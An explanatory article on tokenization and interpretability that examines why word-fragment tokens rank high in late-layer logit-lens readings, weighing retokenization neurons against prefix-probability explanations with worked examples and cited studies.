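# Why word fragments appear in the late-layer predictions of language models

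## How a transformer predicts a word in pieces

Large language models write text one token at a time. A token is an entry in the model's fixed vocabulary and can be a whole word, part of a word, or a symbol. Frequent English words tend to have their own token, while rarer words take two or more, so the model has to produce a first piece and then the rest. Many papers call the first piece a prefix, though it need not be a linguistic prefix such as "un-". Most of these models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Researchers can decode the state after any layer into the vocabulary to see which next tokens score highest. In late layers, these often include word fragments, especially pieces that begin words, and researchers have not settled why.

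In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-13B, a 40-layer open model from Meta, the Malayalam word for "tiger" and asked for it in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The model answered in Devanagari with a word that reads "kaduva" in Latin letters. They plotted the entries decoded between layers 20 and 40, which included "ka", "adu" and "va", Latin-letter pieces of that word. Across 130 samples, they also measured how often a Latin-letter piece was the top prediction, with a probability above 0.1, in the last ten layers of the newer Llama-3.1-8B. They found such pieces for all five target scripts, at higher rates than an earlier study had measured for translation, repetition and fill-in-the-blank prompts. Transliteration probably makes the effect look stronger because the task is about spelling.

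### Where the pieces come from

Developers usually fix the vocabulary before they train the model, commonly with byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts from single characters or bytes. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a large body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want. It does not consider grammar or meaning when choosing which pairs to join.

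A toy example shows how this affects stems, the parts of words to which endings attach. Suppose the text contains "rolling" ten times, "patrol" four times and "pat" three times, and that the leftmost pair goes first in a tie.

| Step | Pair joined | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r + o | 14 | ro |
| 2 | ro + l | 14 | rol |
| 3 | rol + l | 10 | roll |
| 4 | roll + i | 10 | rolli |
| 5 | rolli + n | 10 | rollin |
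| 6 | rollin + g | 10 | rolling |
| 7 | p + a | 7 | pa |
| 8 | pa + t | 7 | pat |
| 9 | pat + rol | 4 | patrol |

The tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, splits any later word by replaying these merges in the same order. This turns "patrol" into a single token but splits "patrolling", which the toy text never contained, into "pat" and "rolling". By step 6 the last seven letters of "patrolling" have become "rolling", and by step 8 the first three have become "pat". Step 9 requires a separate "rol", but those letters are already part of "rolling", so the token for "patrol" cannot appear in the longer word.

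*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 also splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling", neither of which matches "patrol" or "-ing". Such splits raise the question of whether a model first predicts a stem and then splits the word differently for output. The paper's other examples include "Northeastern", which becomes "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", with no token for "north" or "east", and "Hawaii", which takes two tokens with a capital letter and four without.

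English words are split less often than words in other languages, because most vocabularies are built from mostly English text. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, on lists of simple, mostly concrete words. Only 45 of the 104 German words were single tokens, as were 15 of the 115 Russian words and 1 of the 99 Estonian words. A Chinese character without its own token is split into the bytes that encode it, so a fragment can be smaller than a single written character.

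Most vocabularies also mark where words begin. In Llama-2, a token can carry a leading-space marker, which papers print as an underscore, so the first piece of "northeastern" is "_n". The "he" in the middle of that word and the pronoun "_he" are separate entries with separate numbers attached to them. A token with the marker starts a new word, but a word can also start without the marker when it follows an opening quotation mark or bracket. No marker shows where a word ends. "_patrol" might be complete, or "s" might follow, and only the next token shows which. This makes "fragment" an imprecise label for tokens read off a plot, because many tokens are whole words in one sentence and pieces of longer words in another.

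A vocabulary usually allows several ways to split the same word into tokens. Llama-2's includes "f", "fl" and "flow" as well as "flower". The tokenizer always produces one particular split, the canonical tokenization, and ordinary training text contains only that one. As a precaution, Wendler and colleagues still counted the other splits when they estimated how much probability the model gave to an English word, adding up the probabilities of every token that could start the word, with and without the leading space.

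### From a vector to a prediction

Inside the model each token is a long list of numbers, a vector. Llama-2-7B uses 4,096 numbers per token and has 32 layers. Every layer computes an update from the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones, and adds it to what was there before. In symbols adapted from Wendler and colleagues, where $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $j$ and $u_i^{(j)}$ is the update that layer $j$ computes for that position:

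$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + u_i^{(j)}$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Before the first layer, the vector represents the token at position $i$. Training shapes the layers so that after the last one, layer $m$, the model can use the vector to predict the token at position $i+1$. The shift from the current token to the next must happen somewhere within the layers.

The last step turns the vector into a choice among tokens. The model normalizes it, which sets its overall scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, its logit:

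$$z = W_U \,\mathrm{Norm}\left(h_i^{(m)}\right), \qquad P(\text{next token} = t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

The second formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs again to get the next.

Each logit is a dot product, so a token scores high when the vector points in the direction of that token's row. Each token has only one row for all its uses. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with "bug", which has the same row whether the text is about insects or software. Likewise, "pat" has the same row whichever word it begins. "Patrolling" has no row in Llama-2, so the model can only express it by scoring "pat" high at one step and "rolling" high at the next.

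### The logit lens

The vector keeps the same length all the way up, and nothing prevents a researcher from applying the final step early. That is the logit lens. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, write it as

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}\left(h^{(j)}\right) = W_U \,\mathrm{Norm}\left(h^{(j)}\right)$$

For the last layer, this is the model's output. For an earlier layer $j$, it is the prediction the model would make if every remaining layer added nothing. Researchers usually print the results as a grid, with layers on one axis, positions on the other, and the top token in each cell.

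The method dates from a 2020 blog post on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before. Its author ran the largest version, with 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, often of the right part of speech. The middle layers gave better guesses, which then moved gradually towards the final prediction, often coming close to it long before the last layer. The token just read almost never appeared among the top guesses, even after the first layer, although the author had expected it to fade slowly.

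Word fragments appeared in those grids from the start. After the words "GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate layer predicted "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor", a neuroscience term), and later layers predicted "oregressive" instead. Both fragments make sense as continuations because the text had already begun a word with "aut".

Later work on other models broadly fits that history. Wendler and colleagues tested Llama-2 on translation and fill-in-the-blank prompts and found that readings from the first half of the layers were close to uniform over the vocabulary, with about 14 bits of entropy out of a maximum of about 15. Recognisable words appeared only in later layers. When the prompt called for a Chinese word, the middle layers first favoured its English equivalent, and the Chinese token overtook it in roughly the last five layers. So a late-layer reading can have the right meaning but show a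 token that the model will not output.

The lens is an approximation, and it can fail in ways that matter for fragments. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the reading shows what information is present in a vector, which may differ from what the model will write or what the later layers use. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may no longer be among the top predictions by layer 20.

### Activation patching

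To find out what a vector does, researchers have to change it and observe the output. The standard method is activation patching, which starts with a clean run where the model gets a prompt such as "The capital of Canada is" and answers "Ottawa". The researcher then alters the input, for instance by adding noise, until the model no longer gives that answer. Next, the researcher repeats the altered run but replaces the vector at one layer and position with the one saved from the clean run, and the remaining layers compute from there. If the model answers "Ottawa" again, the copied vector contained the information needed for the answer. If nothing changes, the information was elsewhere, or the later layers could not use it from that position. Repeating this for every layer and position produces a map of where patching restores the answer. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual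 LLMs Think In English?*, made such maps for capital cities in several languages and found that the facts were located in similar layers regardless of language.

The altered run can also be a different task. Gupta and colleagues had Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, and saved the vector from which it was about to answer. They then copied that vector into a run where the model was answering a multiple-choice question with options A to D. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters. When they copied it past a certain depth, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The later layers could recover the right kind of answer from the rest of the prompt only when the vector was copied no deeper than that.

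Patches can be smaller than a whole vector. Gurgurov and colleagues worked with Hindi sentences in Devanagari and in Latin letters, and copied the output of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one position to another. Patching five heads in the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B was enough to switch the output from Latin letters to Devanagari. Patching them only at the first token of the answer switched the script in 36 per cent of cases, while patching them at every step switched it in all cases. The model seems to need the heads' contribution again for each new token.

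### Before the word and inside it

In the sentence "The guards were patrolling", the word "patrolling" is split into two pieces, "pat" and "rolling". At "were", the model predicts the first piece of the next word, and almost any word could follow, such as "patrolling", "asleep" or "armed". If the next word is "patrolling", the right output is "pat". At "pat", the right output is "rolling", and the text so far rules out most of the alternatives.

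Some evidence suggests that the second step is easier. Gupta and colleagues gave four models factual questions with answers of one, two or three tokens and recorded the earliest layer at which each answer token reached a given rank, using a version of the lens with a learned correction for each layer. The first token of a longer answer reached that rank at a much later layer than the second and third. Their example is "New York City", whose tokens are whole words, so the result applies to pieces of a single word only by analogy. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave the model the context and the correct first token of a two- to four-token concept, and let it write the rest. It matched the remaining tokens exactly in 89.9 per cent of cases.

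The meaning of a fragment in a late layer depends on whether the model is in the middle of a word or about to start one. In the middle of a word, a continuation piece is the correct output and needs no special explanation. Before a word, a first piece needs none either if the model goes on to write it. Three cases are puzzling: a first piece that ranks high although the model then writes a word that has its own token, a piece of a word the model never writes, and a piece without the leading-space marker where a new word should start. Every position in the "tiger" plot is a puzzling case, because the model never wrote any of the plot's Latin-letter pieces.

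The first piece of a word is also ambiguous when the model predicts it, though it seldom is once the whole word has been written. Wendler and colleagues had this problem when they tried to distinguish French predictions from English ones. "Photographier" and "photograph" both begin with the token "photo", so a high score for "photo" could not show which language the model was predicting. They dropped such words from their lists.

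One explanation for the fragments, called retokenization, is that the model holds a whole word internally and its late layers convert that word into the tokens it will write. Another is that a first piece ranks high because it collects the probability of every continuation that starts with it. In an example from Gong and colleagues, "black" starts both "black hole" and "black coffee". The third is that the decoding itself is part of the cause. He and colleagues lend this some support by finding that two lenses that differ only in the text used to fit them can rank different tokens first from the same vector.

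## The view that late layers turn a word back into tokens

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron in the last layer of a language model that fires on the token "st" and makes "rag" more likely to come next. This helps the model write "stragglers" as "st", "rag" and "glers". Another neuron fires on "n" and makes "app" more likely, as in "nappies" ("n", "app" and "ies"). The researchers interpreted such neurons as evidence of retokenization, in which late layers turn a word back into tokens.

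### How to read what a neuron promotes

Each transformer layer has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The MLP's units are called neurons. A neuron compares the vector at its position with a fixed list of input weights and produces one number, its activation. It then multiplies a second fixed list, its output weights, by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its activation is high.

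The output weights form a vector of the same length as the residual stream, so researchers can multiply them by the unembedding matrix, much as they do with a whole vector in the logit lens. A neuron with activation $a$ and output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ changes the logits by roughly

$$\Delta z \approx a \, W_U \, w_{\text{out}}$$

The product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ has one entry per token. Suppose the entry for "rag" is 0.8 and most others are near zero. At an activation of 3, the neuron adds 2.4 to the logit of "rag", which multiplies its odds against an unaffected token by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11. This calculation is approximate because the final normalization rescales the whole vector. For neurons before the last layer, it also ignores what later layers do with the neuron's output.

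Elhage and colleagues used this calculation to check their interpretations of neurons in a one-layer model. One neuron appeared to fire only on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed-case letters and digits. Its output weights raised the scores of tokens typical of such strings and lowered the scores of common English words, as expected if the interpretation was right.

Miller and Neo (2023), in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, combined the calculation with activation patching. They found a prompt about an apple for which GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64 per cent. Replacing "apple" with "lemon" made "a" the top prediction. They then copied the activations of single neurons from the apple run into the lemon run. One neuron in layer 31 restored half of the lost difference between the logits of "an" and "a", about as much as all the neurons of that layer together. Its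 output weights matched "an" better than they matched any other token in the vocabulary.

### Why a model would need this step

The argument for retokenization starts from a mismatch between the units a model computes with and the tokens it can output. Elhage and colleagues found early neurons that respond to whole words made of several tokens, such as one that fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending". Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, later traced this merging of tokens into words to the early layers of twelve models. In the middle layers, Elhage and colleagues found neurons for more abstract properties, including one that fires on a number only when it is a count of people. If the model works with words and concepts from then on, it has to turn them back into tokens before the output. Elhage and colleagues described a duality between early features that recognise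 certain multi-token words and late features that write them out.

Turning a word back into tokens is a task of its own, as "patrolling" shows. Llama-2 has to start the word with "pat", although patting something has nothing to do with what guards do. The connection comes only from how the tokenizer splits the word, so the model has to learn it separately for each such word. The split can also change with capitalisation, as it does for "Hawaii". A model that handles spelling only in its last layers can use the same internal representation for both versions.

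Elhage and colleagues compared a neuron like the one for "stragglers" to an extra entry in the output vocabulary. Unlike a real entry, it is available only when the preceding tokens meet certain conditions. Each run of the model produces only one token, so after writing "st", the model must either retrieve the word from earlier positions through attention or work it out again from the text.

This argument is persuasive only if the middle layers represent a particular word. A model could instead narrow down the next token gradually without ever representing one. Even if it does represent a word, converting that word into tokens may not require special late neurons. The internal vector for "patrolling" could point partly in the direction of "pat" from the layer where it first forms, and the unembedding matrix would then be enough to predict "pat".

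### What should happen before a word

Elhage and colleagues did not spell out what their view implies for the position just before a word, but the main consequences follow from it. Suppose the text reads "The guards were" and the model's internal vector represents "patrolling" as the next word. "Patrolling" has no token of its own, so a logit-lens reading of the middle layers might show related words, such as "patrol" or "guard". The score of its first piece, "pat", should then climb in the late layers. The first pieces of other words should not climb, however common those words are.

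Interventions should also show that the model represents the word before converting it into tokens. If researchers replace the vector before the conversion with one that represents a different word, the model should write that word's first piece. If they disable the neurons that do the conversion, "pat" should no longer be the top prediction, but the earlier layers should still contain the information about "patrolling".

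These predictions are harder to test when more than one word is likely. If "patrolling" and "sleeping" are both likely, the late layers could raise the probability of the first piece of each, and the result would look much the same as if each piece had the combined probability of many words. A clean test needs a context where only one word is likely, such as a dictionary definition.

Retokenization most easily explains a first piece when the model goes on to write the whole word. The Latin-letter pieces of "kaduva" are harder to explain, because the model never wrote them. The late layers would have to start spelling the word in Latin letters and then switch to Devanagari. A first piece that ranks high just before the model writes a word with its own token is no easier to explain, unless the piece begins another word that the model was close to writing.

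The "an" neuron comes closest to the predicted pattern. It sits in a late layer, and its activation depends on a noun that the model has not yet written. But the prompt had already named the fruit, and "an" is a complete word there, so the neuron did not have to split a word into tokens.

### Spelling or token pairs

The neurons for "stragglers" and "nappies" both act after the model has produced the first piece of the word. They therefore concern the pieces that continue a word, where fragments are expected. The "stragglers" neuron cannot explain why "st" ranked high one step earlier. It also doesn't show whether the model had already selected "stragglers" at that step or did so only after producing "st".

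There is also a simpler explanation for the same firing. In any large body of text, some tokens follow "st" more often than others, and a neuron could store the fact that "rag" is one of them. It would then fire on every "st", whatever the sentence was about. Researchers call a prediction from the current token alone a bigram prediction:

$$P(\text{next} = \text{"rag"} \mid \text{current} = \text{"st"})$$

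Elhage and colleagues favored the spelling interpretation for neurons late in the network. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, give some support for using depth this way. They froze the weights of Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to about a billion parameters, then searched for a small subset of weights that could make bigram predictions with all the others set to zero, except the embedding and normalization parameters. About 10 million parameters were enough regardless of model size, and the first layer's MLP held the largest share. If models handle token pairs mostly in early layers, a neuron that raises the score of "rag" in the last layer is more likely to be doing something other than predicting bigrams.

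But that inference is weak. Chang and Bergen also found that the subset spread across more layers as training went on. They contrast their result with that of Voita and colleagues, who found neurons in all layers that respond to a specific token by promoting likely successors. Although a small subset is sufficient for bigram predictions, other neurons elsewhere in the model could also produce them.

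A better test would keep "st" fixed and change the text before it. One set of sentences would call for "stragglers", for instance by describing the last runners in a race, and another would call for a different word that begins with "st". A neuron that spells "stragglers" should fire only in the first set, while a bigram neuron should fire equally in both. "Nappies" needs a similar test of whether the text before "n" affects the neuron, because few continuations are likely after "n" and "app", and a model could predict "ies" without having represented the whole word.

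For whole words, there is evidence that earlier text matters. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied neurons in the last five layers of GPT-2 Large whose output weights strongly match one token. They collected the prompts that activated each neuron most and looked for attention heads that contributed to the activation in only some of those prompts. One head helped activate the "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". The "number" neuron received input from one head for rankings ("number one") and from another for identification ("passport number").

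So a late neuron that promotes one token can depend on a phrase or a meaning as well as on the token just read. The effect varied considerably. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations of when each head was active and then use them to classify new prompts. The mean score was about 0.575, compared with roughly 0.5 for guessing. They did not test whether word fragments behave the same way.

### How far the original evidence goes

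Elhage and colleagues found their neurons in models they had altered to make neurons easier to interpret. They replaced the usual activation function with one they named SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Under this function, large activations suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes approximately (2, 0, 2, 0). Evaluators who did not know which model a neuron came from found a plausible explanation for about 60 per cent of neurons in SoLU models with up to 40 layers, compared with about 35 per cent in ordinary models. With 64 layers, the difference was smaller, at 42 per cent compared with 33 per cent. Feucht and colleagues therefore note that the retokenization neurons come from "specially-constructed models".

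The researchers called the division into early, middle and late roles "very preliminary". They presented their neurons as a few selected examples, without trying to be systematic, and wrote that they were not very confident in most of their theories about individual neurons.

After publication, they became more pessimistic about judging a neuron by the texts that activate it most, as the evaluators had done. Such texts show what a neuron responds to when it fires strongly, but little about its weaker activations. For one neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", a member of the team sorted around a thousand examples by hand. At low activation levels, unrelated examples were much more common after the extra normalization step that follows SoLU in these models.

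This limitation especially matters for the token-pair objection. A list of top examples can show "st" followed by "rag" repeatedly, but it would usually leave out texts in which "st" began some other word. Those are the texts that could be used to distinguish a spelling neuron from a bigram neuron.

### Later work on standard models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that recur across five GPT-2 models with different random starting weights. In GPT-2 Medium, neurons that promote a coherent set of tokens became more common from about the middle layers onwards, and the pattern largely held in five Pythia models. One such neuron promotes years between 1700 and 2050. Another promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that do not, which shifts probability from continuing the current word to starting a new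 one. Both act on whole classes of tokens, so neither is enough to spell a particular word.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that late neurons like the one for "stragglers" are common. Neurons that fire on one specific token, including pieces of words, appeared mostly in the first two layers. But Gurnee and colleagues looked for them only among neurons that recur across models, which made up 1 to 5 per cent of the total. A neuron for a single rare word could easily be absent from that group.

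A blog post, *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B*, applied the output-weight calculation to a newer model and found that the neurons closest to a vocabulary token lie mostly in the later layers. Its author asked whether these neurons translate internal concepts back into tokens, but left the question open. Output weights alone are not enough to answer it, because a bigram neuron and a spelling neuron for "rag" would look identical by that measure.

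Single neurons may also be the wrong unit of analysis. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) separates the input weights of one neuron in Google's open model Gemma-2-2B into several channels, including ones for expressions of time, negation, and graphical interface programming terms. For each channel it examined, the study generated 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 neutral ones, and compared the activations. If one neuron can respond to such different things, a neuron that raises "rag" after "st" may have other roles that a few examples would miss.

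*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) studies groups of neurons instead. It sorts groups in Llama-3.1-8B by their effect on the next token, using up to 100 text examples per group and the model's top predictions before and after removing the group's neurons. One category covers groups that finish a common word the tokenizer has split. The paper's example is "arch", which can become "archives" or "archaic", depending on the word that follows.

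This is better evidence that standard models have dedicated machinery for continuation pieces than a few selected neurons in altered models are. But a group that can complete several words from the same beginning has a broader role than the extra vocabulary entry Elhage and colleagues had in mind. It would still need information about which word to complete, either from a word the model already represents or directly from the surrounding text.

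Another category in the same scheme, for first pieces, covers groups that raise one token or short fragment in unrelated contexts. Examples include "D" and "W" with a leading space, "wh" and "Pre-". According to its description, the raised tokens are often wrong. By contrast, a neuron that retokenizes "patrolling" into "pat" should raise "pat" only when "patrolling" is the next word. A group that raises "W" regardless of context could put a first piece among the top predictions even if the model represented no word that begins with it.

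## The view that a first piece collects the probability of many words

A first piece can also rank high before a new word because many possible words begin with it. If several of them are plausible, the model has to put their combined probability on the one token they share. This explanation doesn't require the model to have chosen a word internally, and it would hold even for a model that had learned only how often each token follows a given context.

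### The sum behind a first piece

Most modern language models define probabilities over strings of tokens instead of strings of characters, as *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) sets out. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, define the prefix probability of a token string as the total probability of all complete strings that start with it. For a token $t$ that might follow the text $s$, this gives

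$$P(t \mid s) = \sum_{c \text{ begins with } t} P(c \mid s)$$

where $c$ runs over every possible continuation of $s$ to the end of the text. If each word has only one split, the same sum also works word by word:

$$P(t \mid s) = \sum_{w:\ \text{first token of } w \text{ is } t} P(w \mid s)$$

Here $P(w \mid s)$ is the probability that the next word is $w$. The second formula requires a tokenizer that splits each word independently of its neighbours. Pimentel and Meister (2024) report in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* that most tokenizers do this.

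The following numbers are invented. The text so far is "The guards were", and three of the likely next words start with "pat".

| Next word | Tokens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| asleep | asleep | 0.15 |
| patrolling | pat + rolling | 0.10 |
| patronising | pat + ron + ising | 0.08 |
| patting | pat + ting | 0.07 |
| all others | various, none with a first token above 0.15 | 0.60 |

The token "pat" has a probability of 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.07 = 0.25 and ranks first, although "asleep" is the most likely word at 0.15. The logit for "pat" must therefore be higher than the logit for "asleep" by ln(0.25/0.15), or about 0.5. A model that always takes the top token would write "pat" and then "rolling", producing a word with a probability of 0.10 instead of the more likely "asleep".

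In the model's own probabilities, a first piece has the total probability of the words that start with it by definition, because a word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This identity helps explain the prediction because of how the model is trained. Suppose that in 25 of every 100 similar contexts in the training text, the next word starts with "pat". The model then minimizes its average loss by giving "pat" a probability of 0.25. A table of counts would give the same number without representing any word.

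The neuron groups in Llama-3.1-8B that raise "W" in unrelated contexts may have a similar origin. Many words and names begin with "W", so raising it could slightly improve the model's predictions on average when the context gives little information about the next word. "W" would still be wrong in most cases, which fits the description of these groups.

### Before the word and after its first piece

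The sum includes only continuations that begin with the token. "Patrolling" contains "rolling" but does not start with it, so its 0.10 adds nothing to the probability of "rolling" at this position. The token "rolling" has no leading space, so it could come next only if the text continued as "wererolling". This is why many of the top predictions before a word can be first pieces, while the later pieces of the same words have probabilities close to zero.

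The sum also explains how a first piece can rank high when the model goes on to write something else. If "asleep" had a probability of 0.30 and the three "pat" words kept their probabilities, the model's top choice would be "asleep", with "pat" close behind at 0.25. But the sum can't explain why a piece that lacks the leading-space marker ranks high where a new word should start. The Latin-letter pieces of "kaduva" are also hard to explain this way, because "ka" could only collect the probability of answers in Latin letters, and the model was about to answer in Devanagari.

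Once the model has written "pat", every word that starts differently is out. The three remaining candidates keep their proportions, so each probability is divided by 0.25:

$$P(\text{patrolling} \mid \text{pat}) = \frac{0.10}{0.25} = 0.40$$

"Patronising" rises to 0.32 and "patting" to 0.28. The narrowing also holds in general. If $W$ is the next word and $T$ its first token, the uncertainty about the word, measured as entropy, splits into two parts:

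$$H(W) = H(T) + H(W \mid T)$$

On average, writing the first piece of a word reduces uncertainty about the whole word by the amount of uncertainty there was about the piece. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that the first token of a multi-token answer reaches a given rank at a later layer than the tokens after it, though that finding could have other causes.

The next token may still be hard to predict when the first piece is itself a word. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) compares "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into "_mat" and "ron". After "_mat", the model divides probability among "ron", "_in" and every other word that could follow "mat".

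### Token probability and word probability

The same example shows why a token's probability can be a poor guide to the probability of the word it spells. "Matron" is more plausible than "mat" in that context, but the token "_mat" must be at least as likely as "matron" because "matron" begins with it. In a logit-lens plot, "_mat" would look like a prediction of the word "mat".

Oh and Schuler prove that calculating a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens can produce word probabilities that sum to more than 1. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 to "_mat" as the next token, and a probability of 1 to "ron" as the token after it. Then "matron" has a probability of 1, but so does "mat", because "_mat" is its only token, and the two probabilities sum to 2.

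The solution is to include the probability that the word ends. Pimentel and Meister work this out for "mark" after "She saw the". With $B$ for the event that the next token starts a new word or that the text ends, their formula is

$$P(\text{mark} \mid s) = P(\text{\_mark} \mid s)\,\frac{P(B \mid s, \text{\_mark})}{P(B \mid s)}$$

The numerator excludes "marker", "marked" and other longer words. The denominator accounts for the chance that "the" continued into a longer word. In an invented example, "_mark" has a probability of 0.20, the word ends after it 70 per cent of the time, and the denominator is 1. The word "mark" then has a probability of 0.14, and the remaining 0.06 belongs to longer words. A token that looks like a whole word can therefore outrank "asleep", at 0.15, even when the word itself would not.

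The result depends on which tokens count as the start of a new word. A comma can follow "mark" without a leading space, so a researcher who treats punctuation as a word boundary has to include the comma in $B$. Some tokenizers avoid most of this problem by marking where words end. The complete word "mark" and the "mark" in "marker" are then different tokens, and a plot can show them separately. GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 instead mark where words begin.

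Both papers tested whether the correction helps word probabilities predict human reading times, which is an indirect measure of how much it matters. Pimentel and Meister found small improvements on four English datasets with GPT-2 and Pythia models. The improvements were significant for only a few individual models but consistent across all of them. Oh and Schuler found that the correction made predictions worse with Pythia on two of those datasets. They suspect that the two teams' different statistical models explain the disagreement. They expect the correction to matter most where the next word boundary is unlikely, for instance where the model expects a comma.

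### Why a word with its own token adds nothing to a shorter piece

"Patrol" begins with "pat", as "patrolling" does, but it does not add to the probability of "pat" if it has its own token. In that case the tokenizer never splits "patrol" into "pat" and "rol", so the training text contains no example in which the token "pat" starts that word. Likewise, "flower" does not add to the probability of "f", "fl" or "flow" in Llama-2.

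A first piece collects the probability of the words that the tokenizer splits with that piece first, and spelling alone doesn't show which words those are. Vieira and colleagues give the example of GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits "Thing" at the start of a text into "T" and "hing", even though its vocabulary also contains "Th" and "ing". The probability of "Thing" therefore counts toward "T" and not the longer "Th".

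Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, state the rule formally. They call a token sequence invalid if turning it into text and tokenizing that text again gives a different sequence. Invalid sequences have zero probability in tokenized training data. After a valid sequence, any next token that would make the whole sequence invalid also has zero probability.

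Phan and colleagues' simplest case is a language with two letters, A and B, and a vocabulary of "AA", "A" and "B". The tokenizer always takes the longest match from the left. If the text continues after the token "A", the next letter must be B, because a second A would have produced "AA". A perfectly trained model therefore predicts "B" with certainty, however often A follows A in the original text. They call this mismatch between token and character predictions tokenization bias. More training data does not remove it, because the model already predicts the tokens correctly.

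The same rule determines how to compute the probability that the next letters are "bee". In another of their examples, "beer" has its own token, while "been" and "beep" start with the token "b". The total is

$$P(\text{bee}) = P(\text{beer}) + P(\text{b}) \, P(\text{ee} \mid \text{b})$$

The token "b" collects "been" and "beep" but gets nothing from "beer". Adding up the two routes recovers the probability of the letters.

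Phan and colleagues tested the idea on a small model with GPT-2's architecture and six layers, trained on random strings of A and B. They had generated the strings, so they knew the true probability of each next letter. Estimates that added up all the routes matched the true values, while estimates from the next-token probabilities alone were far from them and sometimes zero. The model had learned the letter probabilities even though its token predictions seemed to contradict them.

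A large model can show the same effect on ordinary text. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-2 the unfinished text "Hello, worl". The model's most likely continuation produced "Hello, worlwide", even though the obvious next letter is "d". "World" has its own token, so GPT-2 would not have seen the pieces of "worl" followed by "d" in training.

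Under this rule, if "pat" and "patrol" both rank high in a plot before a word, the two tokens stand for separate sets of words. The probability of "pat" comes from words like "patrolling", and none comes from "patrol". The rule also casts some doubt on Wendler and colleagues' precaution of adding up the probabilities of all tokens that could start an English word. In the final distribution, counting "f" towards "flower" mostly adds the probability of other words that begin with "f".

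### How much probability goes to other splits

A trained model follows this rule only approximately. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so some probability always goes to splits that the tokenizer would never produce. The sum then has to run over splits as well as words:

$$P(t \mid s) = \sum_{w} \; \sum_{\substack{d \text{ spells } w \\ d \text{ begins with } t}} P(d \mid s)$$

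where $d$ is any sequence of tokens that spells $w$. "Flower" now adds something to "f", but only as much as the model gives to the splits of "flower" that start with "f".

In clear contexts, a first piece collects very little probability. Vieira and colleagues (2024) looked at every way GPT-2 could produce a text that starts with "Hello, worl". The single token "_world" accounted for 98.2 per cent of the probability. Most of the rest went to longer words with their own tokens, such as "worldwide". None of the other options listed in the paper had more than 0.01 per cent.

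Another of their examples shows how much a wrong split can lower a word's probability. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gave "_one" a probability of 0.98. When the prompt ended with an extra space, that space became a separate token. The model would then have needed "one" without the marker to write the same text, and it gave that token a probability of 0.0000005.

Small amounts at each token add up over a long text. Vieira and colleagues (2025) estimated $Z$, the probability that a model generates a text split exactly as the tokenizer would split it. Ruling out all other splits divides the probability of each canonical text by $Z$, which saves $-\log_2 Z$ bits per text. The table shows the savings on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and the values of $Z$ calculated from them.

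| Model | Bits saved per text | Share of generated texts with only canonical splits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.9 | 27% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.0 | 25% |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.2 | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.5 | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.8 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 38% |

Between a quarter and just over half of the generated texts are canonical throughout. These shares can be low even when wrong splits are rare, because a single wrong split anywhere makes a text non-canonical. The GPT-2 texts could be up to 1,024 tokens long. If most of them reached that limit, the figure for GPT-2 Medium would correspond to only about one wrong split in every 700 tokens.

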